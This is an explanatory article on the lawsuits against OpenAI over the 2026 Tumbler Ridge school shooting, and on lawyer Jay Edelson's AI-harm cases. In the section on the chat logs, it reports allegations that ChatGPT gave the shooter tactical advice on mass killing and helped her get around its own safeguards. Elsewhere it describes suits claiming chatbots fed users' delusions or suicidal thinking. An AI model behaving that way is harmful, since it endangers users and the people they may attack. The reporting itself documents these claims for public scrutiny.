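# The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits and Jay Edelson's cases against OpenAI

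## Who is suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting?

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are civil cases against OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They arose from a mass shooting on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in northeastern British Columbia, Canada. The plaintiffs are victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the local school district. OpenAI admits that it closed the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the attack and did not tell the police. The plaintiffs argue that the law required a warning and that a warning would have prevented the killings. OpenAI says it had no duty to warn. Much of the rest of the story comes from the plaintiffs' complaints, whose claims are only allegations until the defendants admit them or the plaintiffs prove them.

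### The shooting

The shooter was Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18. According to authorities cited by The New York Times (2026), she took two guns from her home, killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother, and then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant and shot two other students before killing herself. *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Brumfiel, 2026), published by NPR, describes the guns as a long gun and a modified handgun, and the boy as her half-brother. Nine people died, including the shooter, two victims at home and six at the school.

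Some accounts wrongly place all eight deaths at the school, including Q107's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI* and the website of the plaintiffs' American lawyers, Edelson PC (2026). The mistake may date from the first hours, since the authorities learned of the killings at the home only after those at the school. The number of injured is less settled. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, put it at around two dozen, while the Times counted two students who were shot and survived. The larger figure may include people who were hurt but not shot.

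Because Van Rootselaar is dead, there can be no criminal trial for the killings. The civil suits are therefore one of the few places where evidence about her use of ChatGPT might come out under oath.

### The plaintiffs and their lawyers

The best-known plaintiff is Maya Gebala, who was 12. According to IBTimes UK, Van Rootselaar shot her three times at close range as she tried to lock the school library door to protect other students. She survived with catastrophic injuries and was still in intensive care when Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued by Families of Canada School Shooting Victims* (2026) appeared in late April. Her mother, Cia Edmonds, is suing alongside her.

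Their case is one of seven that reached court together in April, five on behalf of people who died and two on behalf of people who were injured. CP24's *Tumbler Ridge families seek US$1 billion in OpenAI lawsuit* also named the father of Abel Mwansa Jr., a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar killed. The suits over deaths are wrongful-death claims, in which close relatives sue for their own losses because the person who died cannot sue.

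In September, a larger group of plaintiffs came forward, made up of students and staff who were in the school during the attack. Their lawyers describe them as "injured and traumatized students and educators". Only Deidre Rushlow, who teaches Grade 7 English and humanities, gave a public statement under her own name. CFJC Today's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026) quotes her as saying she had sent her students to the library with her educational assistant. Police say most of the shootings at the school took place there. The group also includes a principal, a teacher who was in the same classroom as her nephew, and siblings who lost sight of each other and each feared the other was dead. A Grade 10 student, whom the lawyers did not name, described hiding in a small storage closet while other students armed themselves with kitchen knives and heavy tools. He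 had watched his teacher perform CPR on a victim for 45 minutes.

Two law firms represent the families and survivors. Jay Edelson, a Chicago lawyer who had already brought several suits against AI companies, is the lead attorney in the American proceedings through his firm, Edelson PC. The Canadian partner is Rice Parsons Leoni & Elliott of Vancouver, with John Rice as lead Canadian counsel. Edelson PC says it takes its cases on contingency, so clients pay nothing unless the firm wins them money. This lets families with modest means sue a very large company. It also gives the lawyers a direct financial stake in the outcome, and the firm's public descriptions of the cases are best read as advocacy.

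### The order of the filings

Edmonds filed the first suit on 9 March 2026, a month after the shooting, in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's main trial court. She sued OpenAI on behalf of herself, Maya and her other daughter, Dahlia. Her claim contained the core of the later suits. She alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass-casualty event and, as CTV News reported, that the chatbot had acted as the shooter's "collaborator, trusted confidant, friend and ally".

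On 29 April the lawyers filed seven new suits in California, and the Vancouver firm told the National Post that the family was withdrawing the British Columbia claim, less than two months after filing it (Knight, 2026, *Seven Tumbler Ridge families file lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). The firm cited Canada's limits on damages as one reason for suing in California. The April complaints added Altman as a defendant, and each asks for a jury trial. They allege negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting (knowingly giving substantial help to another person's wrongful act), product liability (a maker's liability for a defective design or a missing warning) and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices.

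The lawyers promised in April to file at least two dozen more suits, according to Tumbler Ridge Lines' *Thirty more lawsuits against OpenAI*. They filed thirty on 2 September on behalf of the students and staff. These complaints make much the same claims as the April ones, with new allegations about who at OpenAI decided not to call the police. OpenAI denies those allegations.

The province took longer to decide whether to sue. On 7 July it announced that it had hired law firms in Canada and the United States (Hitchins, 2026, *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel*). When the thirty suits appeared, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, supported them, but the province was still only exploring "its own, separate legal action", the Canadian Press reported. It filed in California on 21 September. Its main assertion was that "one telephone call to the RCMP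 could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The plaintiffs say OpenAI should have alerted the RCMP, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. By mid-November the local school district was also suing.

Press totals differ mostly because reporters counted at different times. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* gave a total of 37, made up of seven suits from April and thirty from September. In November, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) gave a total of 41, which included the province and the school district. One suit from each of those would bring the count only to 39, so either other plaintiffs sued during the autumn, or the province or the district filed more than once. These totals count suits, not people. Maya Gebala and her mother, for example, are two plaintiffs in one suit.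 Headlines that refer to "the lawsuit" or "the case" are imprecise because each complaint is a separate action that could in principle end differently from the others.

All 41 are before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a federal trial court that sits in San Francisco and other cities. Negligence and wrongful death are matters of state law in the United States, but federal courts can hear state-law disputes between Americans and foreign citizens when more than $75,000 is at stake.

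### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Most of the argument is about the negligence claim. Negligence in law requires more than carelessness, and a plaintiff must prove all four of its parts to win.

The plaintiff must show that the defendant had a duty, meaning that the law required it to take reasonable care to avoid this kind of harm to this kind of person. It is hard to say whether a company owes that duty to strangers whom one of its users might attack, and OpenAI says it does not. If there was a duty, the plaintiff must then show that the defendant breached it by doing less than a reasonable person or company would have done in its place. The plaintiffs point to OpenAI's decision not to call the RCMP. But a jury could find that OpenAI made a terrible mistake and still took reasonable care, and OpenAI has relied on that distinction in its public statements. Jason Kwon, the company's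 chief strategy officer, said in September that the judgment of the staff who make these decisions "is not infallible".

To prove causation, the plaintiffs have to show that the attack would probably not have happened if OpenAI had acted with proper care, and that the link between the breach and the harm is close enough for the law to hold the company responsible. The province's statement that one telephone call *could* have prevented the shooting is not enough in a civil court, where the plaintiffs have to show that it probably would have. The account was closed eight months before the attack, and much would depend on what the police would have done with a report in June 2025.

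The last part is damage, an actual loss that money can compensate. Nobody will dispute that the bereaved families and Maya Gebala have suffered one. The September suits may meet more resistance here. American courts have traditionally been warier of claims for mainly psychological injury than of claims for bodily injury, and they have developed extra tests for people who witnessed harm to others.

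Altman apologized to the town the week before the April filings, writing, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement." The apology is of limited help to the plaintiffs. OpenAI does not dispute that it failed to alert law enforcement, and Altman did not concede that the law required the company to do so or that a reasonable company would have.

### How a US civil case proceeds, and where these cases stand

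A plaintiff starts a case by filing a complaint, which sets out the facts as the plaintiff sees them and the legal claims based on them. The plaintiff does not need proof yet. Some of the September allegations are made "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they think are true but cannot yet document.

A defendant can answer the complaint point by point or file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case early. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI and Altman asked Corley to dismiss all 41 Tumbler Ridge suits. They argue that they had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, protects conversations with chatbots. They had already argued that British Columbia was a more appropriate place for the litigation, which the individual plaintiffs opposed in a filing of 5 November.

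When a motion to dismiss challenges the legal claims, the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then give the plaintiff anything. Whether Corley dismisses the suits on this ground or lets them go on, she will not have decided if the allegations are true. She can also dismiss some claims and keep others, and judges often allow plaintiffs to rewrite a complaint and try again.

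Claims that survive a motion to dismiss go on to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery can begin before the judge rules on the motion, but defendants often ask to delay it. Discovery is a large part of why these plaintiffs are suing. Rice has said they want all of the shooter's exchanges with ChatGPT and the internal documents that show why OpenAI decided not to contact the Canadian authorities. OpenAI has asked the court to seal the chat records, which would keep them from the public. McIntyre reported that there are thousands of messages.

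After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a decision by the judge without a trial, by arguing that the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. If a dispute remains, a jury hears the witnesses and decides. The plaintiff has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard of proof than in a criminal court. In a federal civil trial, the jurors must normally be unanimous. A judge with dozens of similar suits usually tries a few first, and both sides then use the verdicts to estimate what the others are worth.

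Most American civil suits never reach a jury. The parties can settle at any stage, typically with a payment in return for dropping the claims and no admission of fault. The parties here have tried to negotiate at least once. The day after the September filings, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the new suits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides seek a deal. Eby called the company's conduct inexcusable and disgraceful, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, says it walked away* (2026). Kwon had said a day earlier that OpenAI would "continue to engage in good faith" with the litigation.

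## What did OpenAI know about the shooter, and what did it do?

OpenAI and the plaintiffs agree that in June 2025 the company's software flagged Van Rootselaar's account, employees reviewed it, and OpenAI closed it without calling the police. They disagree about what those employees recommended and whether anyone overruled them, and if so, who and why. The public first learned of this ten days after the shooting, when The Wall Street Journal reported that staff had considered alerting the authorities months earlier. The Canadian Press (2026) reported the story on 20 February, along with the RCMP's confirmation that OpenAI had contacted RCMP investigators after the attack.

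### The flag and the review

Most of what OpenAI admits is in a letter that its vice president of global policy wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had met Solomon and three other ministers two days earlier. The company would find the letter hard to contradict in court, although it is not sworn evidence.

O'Leary confirmed that an automated system had detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should refer her to the police. According to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it had considered alerting Canadian authorities but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so.

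It is less clear how alarming the conversations were. The plaintiffs in the Gebala case allege that the software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". The phrase in the September complaints is "gun violence activity and attack planning", according to Claims Journal. O'Leary mentioned only a violation of the usage policy. If the longer phrase is OpenAI's own label, it helps the plaintiffs, but perhaps less than it seems to, because software that sorts conversations can put a violent short story and a real plan in the same category. That is one reason to have people read the conversations afterwards.

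The suit that Maya Gebala's mother filed in British Columbia in March alleges that Van Rootselaar, then 17, discussed several gun-violence scenarios with ChatGPT over several days, according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting*. In September the American magazine Mother Jones reported that the scenarios targeted a famous real shopping mall, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). A real target makes the conversations harder to dismiss as pure fiction. But it was not her town or her school, so an officer who read about the mall in June 2025 would not have learned from it where she would attack.

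The plaintiffs have given different numbers of reviewers. In March they claimed that twelve employees had read the conversations and judged them a serious threat. In the current suits, McIntyre reported, they mention only two reviewers, who they say thought Van Rootselaar might really hurt people and advised OpenAI to alert the Canadian authorities. Both numbers could be right if a larger group discussed the case and two of its members pushed to alert the authorities. But the March claim that all twelve saw a serious threat is much stronger than the one the plaintiffs make now.

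### Why OpenAI did not call the police

OpenAI admits that it decided against a referral. O'Leary said that, based on what the company could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. Bond reported that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team had concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and had recommended alerting the RCMP.

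These accounts may be compatible, because OpenAI's test had two parts and a threat can be credible without being imminent. A reviewer could have thought Van Rootselaar was dangerous and wanted to call the police, while a manager agreed that she was dangerous but saw no sign that she was about to act. In that case, OpenAI applied its rule correctly, but the rule was a bad one. She attacked eight months later, so the manager would have been right that an attack was not imminent. O'Leary did not say which part of the test the case had failed.

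It is hard to tell how much discretion the rule left to the people applying it. OpenAI posted a summary of its policy in August 2025, two months after it closed the account (quoted in Mother Jones, 2026). According to the summary, a small team reviews the conversations of users who appear to be planning to harm others. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, "we may refer it to law enforcement". The word "may" left OpenAI the option of not reporting a case that met its test.

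OpenAI has given two reasons for caution about reporting users to the police. A spokesperson said after the shooting that the company has to weigh the risk of violence against users' privacy, and the company told the Journal that involving the police unnecessarily can distress users and their families. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that such monitoring "produces lots of false alarms" and that police sometimes mishandle the reports they do get. OpenAI says ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day, so if the company wrongly reported one query in a million, police would receive more than 2,500 false alarms daily.

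That is a good argument against sending automated flags straight to the police, but it is weaker in this case because people had already reviewed the account when OpenAI made its decision and, if the plaintiffs are right, had asked for a referral. Threat assessment specialists, who judge whether someone is likely to turn violent, told Mother Jones that fear of overreporting is a familiar trap. One of them, who works in American law enforcement, described organizations that record a worry, discuss it, and then "talk themselves out of it". A Canadian law enforcement source thought the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk. Both spoke anonymously and were judging from outside the company.

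By the time O'Leary wrote to Solomon, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. She explained that a user might pose a risk of imminent violence without ever discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT, and that mental health and behavioral experts now helped assess difficult cases. Under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police "if it were discovered today".

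She also wrote that OpenAI had changed its referral protocol over "the past several months". This was 16 days after the shooting, so at least some of the changes probably came before it. If the company already had a rule that would have led it to report Van Rootselaar, the plaintiffs can ask why nobody rechecked the accounts it had closed under the old rule. O'Leary did not mention any such check. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked for one a week later. He wanted OpenAI to reassess whether each message it had flagged in the past year should go to the RCMP.

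### Did Chris Lehane's team overrule the reviewers?

The March suit blamed the company's leadership for rejecting the recommendation. In September the plaintiffs alleged that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone who answered to him, rejected it and that Altman ratified the decision. Lehane is a veteran political strategist whose team handles public relations, public policy and political relationships. According to the plaintiffs, he and Altman must approve any decision about reporting a user to the police. They say OpenAI was protecting its reputation, and that the risk of real deaths either "never factored into the calculation" or was one the company accepted. They have not made Lehane a defendant.

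Kwon replied the same day. He told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators reported to Lehane. Kwon said both the investigators and the legal department report to him. He also denied that political or public relations factors had played a part.

Neither side has released a document that would settle this. The plaintiffs plead the point on information and belief, and their wording, "by Lehane himself, or by someone in his chain of command", suggests that they did not know who had made the decision. Kwon should know, but he runs the team whose work is in question, and he was not under oath.

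In the remarks that Bond quotes, Kwon rejects the claims about Lehane and about motive. He does not deny that reviewers recommended calling the RCMP, and he does not say who made the final decision or whether Altman approved it. If the cases reach discovery, an organization chart and a few internal emails should be enough to establish Lehane's role. Motive will be harder to prove, since people seldom write down that they are putting the company's image ahead of someone's safety. If Kwon is right about Lehane, the plaintiffs lose their most damaging explanation for the decision, but they still have the alleged recommendation and OpenAI's admission that it did not alert the police.

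People with inside knowledge of OpenAI's safety work have described it differently. One person with direct knowledge told Mother Jones that its safety leaders take preventing harm very seriously. Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024, before these events, criticized a system in which the only people looking at a company's safety measures "are the same people who make money from it". He did not tell Bond that he knew anything about this decision.

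### The second account

OpenAI admits that Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. O'Leary wrote that the company has a system for catching people who return after a ban, including those banned over violence, and that Van Rootselaar had used a second account "despite this detection system". OpenAI says it discovered the account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police. According to Mother Jones, the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that the company began contacting the RCMP two days after the attack.

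Whether OpenAI should have caught the shooter sooner would depend on details such as whether she had signed up with the same name, phone number or device. O'Leary did not provide those details. She promised that OpenAI would better detect returning users, prioritizing the most dangerous, and periodically check the thresholds at which its automated systems flag violent activity.

Most of what is said about Van Rootselaar's use of the second account is still allegation. The March suit, as quoted by Courthouse News, alleges that she went on planning gun-violence scenarios, including "a mass casualty event like the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting", and that she used ChatGPT for "pseudo-therapy". Her exchanges with the chatbot were not public at the time. A month later, Mother Jones wrote that her use of the second account was still unclear, and fuller claims came only in the autumn.

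A call from OpenAI in June 2025 would have reached police who already knew of the shooter. Officers had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while on drugs. At one point police also took guns from the home and later returned them, though the authorities say she did not use those guns in the attack. She had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospitalization. These facts can help either side. Police might have taken a report about gun violence more seriously because they had a file on her. But they had also received earlier warnings about her, and those had not prevented the attack. Mother Jones thought it difficult to know whether a report from OpenAI would have prevented it.

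### Altman's apology

Altman had promised Eby an apology, and CJDC-TV reported that it came a month later in a letter to a local news outlet. The letter is dated 23 April, according to GDN Online, and mentions that Altman had spoken with Eby and the mayor, Darryl Krakowka. Altman apologized for not alerting the police to "the account that was banned in June", and Newsday quotes him as saying that an apology was necessary "to recognize the harm and irreversible loss" to the community.

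O'Leary had defended the decision as reasonable given the information available to the company in June 2025, whereas Altman apologized for it. The two positions are compatible, but a jury may remember the apology more easily than the explanation.

### Who has seen the conversations

Van Rootselaar exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, and the public had no access to them for most of 2026. The RCMP asked technology companies for information relevant to the attack, and a spokesman, Staff Sergeant Kris Clark, said in September that all of them had complied. He did not say directly that investigators had read the ChatGPT conversations.

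The provincial government had less success. When it sued on 21 September, Attorney General Sharma said OpenAI had refused to give it the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). British Columbia's privacy commissioner, an independent regulator, was also investigating and had ordered the company to produce documents. OpenAI challenged that order in the province's Supreme Court (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province and its co-plaintiffs obtained the logs during the autumn and attached a complete set to a complaint.

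By then Mother Jones had published some of the contents. Its first report, on 24 September, described ChatGPT giving Van Rootselaar tactical advice about mass killing and, on the second account, helping her get around its own safeguards. The report did not disclose its sources. A second report, in November, relied on several unnamed sources and described the chatbot praising her and advising her on a weapons-related project. If the quotations are accurate, the plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI not only failed to report a dangerous user but also supplied a product that helped her. Several of their legal claims rest on the idea that the product helped her.

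Canadian officials responded immediately to the reports. Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make it easier to hold AI companies to account. Eby said that criminal charges should follow if the reporting was accurate. Solomon called the account "horrifying" but would not discuss the details because of the RCMP investigation. His office said he had not previously known about those conversations. OpenAI did not respond to The Canadian Press' requests for comment.

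The magazine's evidence calls for some caution because its parent organization is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, as Mother Jones disclosed in the spring, and because a reporter who picks a few exchanges out of thousands of messages will naturally pick the worst. But Judge Corley, who had the court filings, wrote in December that many of the communications were already publicly known through media coverage, so the published quotations very likely bear some resemblance to the logs. She did not rule on whether the quotations were complete or fair.

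### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and has reportedly responded by citing more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 recommendations to seek professional help. These figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post that summarizes a TechCrunch article about the company's motion. They are OpenAI's own numbers and have come through two intermediaries, so they are less reliable than the company's signed statements. The blog dates the motion to 7 December, but McIntyre had already reported one on 18 November, so OpenAI may have filed more than once.

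If the totals are right, the safeguards often worked, and a reader who saw only the magazine's excerpts would get a false picture of the whole. But the excerpts could still be accurate, since ChatGPT could have refused 1,800 requests and given dangerous help on a handful of others. According to the blog, TechCrunch similarly noted that OpenAI does not necessarily deny in its defense what the chatbot did.

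The number of refusals is also uncomfortable for OpenAI, because ChatGPT treated each of those requests as one it should not fulfill. If many of the refusals came from the second account and concerned violence, the plaintiffs will ask why they did not lead to another human review. The published totals do not break the refusals down by account or subject, so it is impossible to say how strong that point is.

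OpenAI also disputes a claim that updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made it easier for Van Rootselaar to get violent content. OpenAI says she complained about the newer versions and said she would use another company's AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent. If that is true, it may help OpenAI argue that ChatGPT did not cause the attack, since she would have largely stopped using it at some point before the attack. It would not answer the complaint about June 2025, when she was still an active user and the company had access to her conversations.

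### Corley's order of 3 December

OpenAI and Altman wanted the court to keep the chat logs secret. American courts presume that their records are public, and a party that wants to seal important ones must give specific, compelling reasons that outweigh that presumption. Corley found on 3 December that the defendants had not "met their burden", according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She called a blanket request to seal "particularly inappropriate" when so much had already appeared in the press.

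The first of OpenAI's three arguments was that publication might interfere with the RCMP's investigation. Corley replied that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the provincial government opposed it.

OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 American law that restricts when certain online services may disclose their users' messages. Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny, she added that OpenAI had not shown that it was unable to consent to disclosure. The Act allows a service to disclose a message if the sender or the recipient agrees, and someone who types a message to ChatGPT is arguably sending it to OpenAI. This part of the order is narrow, because it left open the possibility that another company with a better argument could show that the Act protects such conversations.

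Corley dismissed the last argument, about British Columbia's privacy law, as a "vague reference". She noted that the requests to seal had been pending for more than a month and that no person or public body from the province had claimed a privacy interest.

Corley granted the plaintiffs' request to black out practical guidance on making explosives or other weapons. Bot Mutiny reports that she also allowed redactions to protect third parties, whom the plaintiffs described as living people. She refused their request to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, writing that how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems was "a central issue in these cases".

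Corley told the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints and related briefs publicly on 8 December. Reports differ on how much of the underlying record would become public. The Canadian Press described an order to publish the chat logs except for the passages on weapons and explosives. According to Bot Mutiny's more detailed account, the 8 December release did not include the complete logs, and the two sides had 14 days to file a joint request about what in them should stay sealed. If Bot Mutiny is right, the public will first see the messages the plaintiffs chose to quote, and will need the full logs to judge OpenAI's objection that the selection was unfair.

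## Who is Jay Edelson, and what AI cases has his firm brought?

Jay Edelson, the lead American lawyer in the Tumbler Ridge cases, became known for suing technology companies over privacy. He grew up outside Boston, studied law at the University of Michigan and started out at firms that defend companies, which he hated. He left to bring his own cases, at first over products such as tainted cat food and toys with lead paint. He filed his first technology suits in the early 2000s, according to a New York Times profile that Consumer Watchdog republished as *Jay Edelson, The Class-Action Lawyer Who May Be Tech’s Least Friended Man*.

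### Privacy suits before AI

Most of his cases were class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. His specialty was applying old laws to new technology. In 1988, after a newspaper published a list of videos a Supreme Court nominee had rented, Congress passed a law to keep such records private. Edelson sued Netflix under that law for keeping the viewing histories of customers who had canceled. Netflix settled for $9 million and agreed to remove former customers' names from their histories within a year.

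Privacy laws of this kind often set a penalty of hundreds or thousands of dollars per violation, which can add up to an enormous sum for a service with millions of customers. A company's best hope is to have the judge dismiss the case or refuse to let it proceed as a class action. If that fails, the company usually starts to consider settling.

Edelson's largest win of this sort was against Facebook. *A Chicago Lawyer, Loathed In Silicon Valley* (Today's General Counsel, 2015) reported that he sued the company at the start of April 2015 for collecting biometric information about people's faces. He argued that Facebook had broken an Illinois law by storing images of users' faces without telling them or getting their permission. Facebook said the suit had no merit, but it eventually paid $650 million, which the legal publisher Lawdragon calls the largest biometric privacy settlement for a single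 state. Edelson PC says the case settled just before trial.

The firm looks for cases itself as well as taking those that clients bring. In 2015 it had three lawyers and a computer analyst whose job was to find ways to sue companies. Its engineers take apart apps and gadgets to look for data leaks. In *Big Tech Vs. Big Privacy Lawsuits*, Roberts (2019) describes how the firm discovered that a Canadian company's app-controlled sex toy was secretly recording how often its owners used it, and won $3.75 million for them.

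In the privacy suits, the companies' standard defense was that nobody had lost money or been hurt. OpenAI can't make that argument about Tumbler Ridge, where people died. The firm has some experience with such cases, since it represented families after the mass shooting in Highland Park, Illinois.

### What critics and defenders say

Sam Altman was among Edelson's early critics. In 2015, when Altman was president of the startup investor Y Combinator, the Times asked him how the technology world felt about Edelson. He answered that people regarded Edelson as "a leech tarted up as a freedom fighter". Eleven years later, Edelson named Altman as a defendant in the Tumbler Ridge suits. The remark shows that the two men were on bad terms long before ChatGPT existed, though it has no bearing on whether OpenAI was negligent.

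Michael Rhodes, a lawyer who had defended Facebook and Sony against the firm, called Edelson's business model "legal gotcha", meaning that Edelson finds a technical violation with a huge theoretical penalty and persuades the company that paying him is cheaper than fighting. Class members often get very little from such settlements, while the lawyers can make millions. A partner at the firm acknowledged the familiar complaint that people get a check for 15 cents.

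Edelson replies that he acts as a sort of private attorney general, forcing companies to change their worst behavior when regulators have not. The Netflix settlement partly supports this claim, because it changed what the company did with its records. Michael Klausner, a Stanford law professor, defended class actions in general, saying "we would be in a much worse world" without them, but added that lawyers can abuse them.

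The firm also works for state attorneys general. It investigates a potential case and hands the results to a state, which sues under its own laws and pays the firm a consulting fee or a share of any settlement. Brian Fitzpatrick, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, told Roberts that this could create conflicts of interest, because campaign contributions might influence an attorney general's choices. The firm had made several $10,000 donations in Illinois, including one to the attorney general at the time. Edelson said it supported politicians who "care about the same issues we do". Fitzpatrick still thought the greater harm came from contracts that take away consumers' right to sue and force them into private arbitration.

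Edelson has also pursued other plaintiffs' lawyers. Edelson PC's *Curriculum Vitae* for him credits his work with leading to the disbarment and criminal conviction of Tom Girardi, a California lawyer who stole from his own clients. Although this is the firm's account of its founder, it is a reason not to group him with the worst of his profession.

OpenAI now objects to the accuracy of the claims against it. When the September suits accused Chris Lehane's team of overruling the safety reviewers, Jason Kwon told Bond it was "so frustrating" to see a lawyer suing the company make false claims about its staff.

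### What the contingency fee rewards

Edelson PC's contingency fee is a share of whatever its clients recover. The Times reported that the firm usually collected 25 percent of its settlements. That figure dates from 2015 and comes from class actions, where a judge has to approve the fee. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have each sued individually, so their fees depend mainly on their own agreements with the lawyers and may be a different percentage.

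On the day of the April filings, Edelson said the plaintiffs would probably seek more than US$1 billion, according to battlefordsNOW's *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A quarter of $1 billion is $250 million, before any split with the Vancouver lawyers. But a lawyer's opening figure is a poor guide to what a jury would award, and the firm could spend years on these cases and earn nothing.

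That risk gives the firm reason to take cases with terrible injuries and a rich defendant, and to turn down weaker claims even when the client has been wronged. The fee therefore works as a rough filter against hopeless suits. But a case that is likely to settle may still be weak at trial, since a company may pay to avoid embarrassment or the release of its internal documents.

The fee can also give the lawyers and their clients different interests. Some families may care most about seeing the chat logs or hearing OpenAI's executives testify, but the lawyers earn nothing from either unless it leads to money. If OpenAI offered a large payment in return for confidentiality, the firm would have a reason to recommend accepting it that a grieving parent might not share. The client would decide, though most clients rely heavily on their lawyer's advice.

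Contingency firms need a steady supply of clients, and Edelson's moved quickly to find them in Tumbler Ridge. The Wall Street Journal reported on the closed account on 20 February. Within about a week the firm, Edelson PC, had published *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), which offered victims' families a free case review and confidential, no-obligation consultations. The small print marked it as attorney advertising and noted that the firm was not admitted to practice in Canada.

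The firm's publicity goes further than the evidence. In February it wrote that OpenAI "potentially knew about the shooting before it happened". By May it was telling prospective clients that the complaints alleged OpenAI "knew about the shooting eight months in advance". The plaintiffs say that in June 2025 the reviewers saw a user who might commit gun violence. That is serious, but it is different from knowing about an attack on a particular school the following February.

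### The firm's AI cases

Edelson PC litigated AI cases before it turned to chatbots. The firm says it represented the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, and obtained an order that barred Clearview from selling its product to private customers nationwide. It also sued a self-described "robot lawyer" on behalf of consumers.

The firm's suits over harm linked to chatbots, in the order it filed them, are:

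- *Raine v. OpenAI*, August 2025. Matthew and Maria Raine are suing over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.
- The Adams case, December 2025. The estate of Suzanne Adams, 83, alleges that ChatGPT fed the paranoid delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself in Connecticut. Microsoft is a defendant alongside OpenAI and Altman.
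- The Gavalas case, March 2026. Joel Gavalas is suing Google over its chatbot, Gemini, which he says drew his son Jonathan, 36, into a delusional world and led him to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport before he died by suicide.
- *Jane Doe v. OpenAI*, April 2026. A woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk and harass her, and Edelson PC's *Artificial Intelligence* says a human reviewer at OpenAI had restored his account after the company's systems shut it down.
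- The Tumbler Ridge cases, seven in April 2026 and thirty more in September.

According to their lawyers, Adams, Doe and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs were harmed by someone else who used ChatGPT. These cases set the firm apart from its main competitors, whose early cases were about harm to the users themselves. They are also harder in one way, because it is easier to establish a company's responsibility to its customers than to strangers.

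The firm's best-paid AI work so far has been in copyright. Authors accused Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, of using their books without permission to train it, and Anthropic settled the class action for $1.5 billion. Lawdragon says Edelson represented publishers' interests. The Information wrote in a 2026 profile that he had "shared in" the settlement, so the whole $1.5 billion can't be credited to his firm.

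### Was the firm first?

In its May 2026 list of cases, Edelson PC says it "filed the first lawsuit in every major category of AI harm". The categories it names are wrongful death, homicide, stalking, mass-casualty planning and copyright.

The claim is wrong for wrongful death suits. In October 2024, ten months before the Raine suit, two other organizations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and Google over a death. In a 2025 petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the two organizations described their case as the first of its kind in the country.

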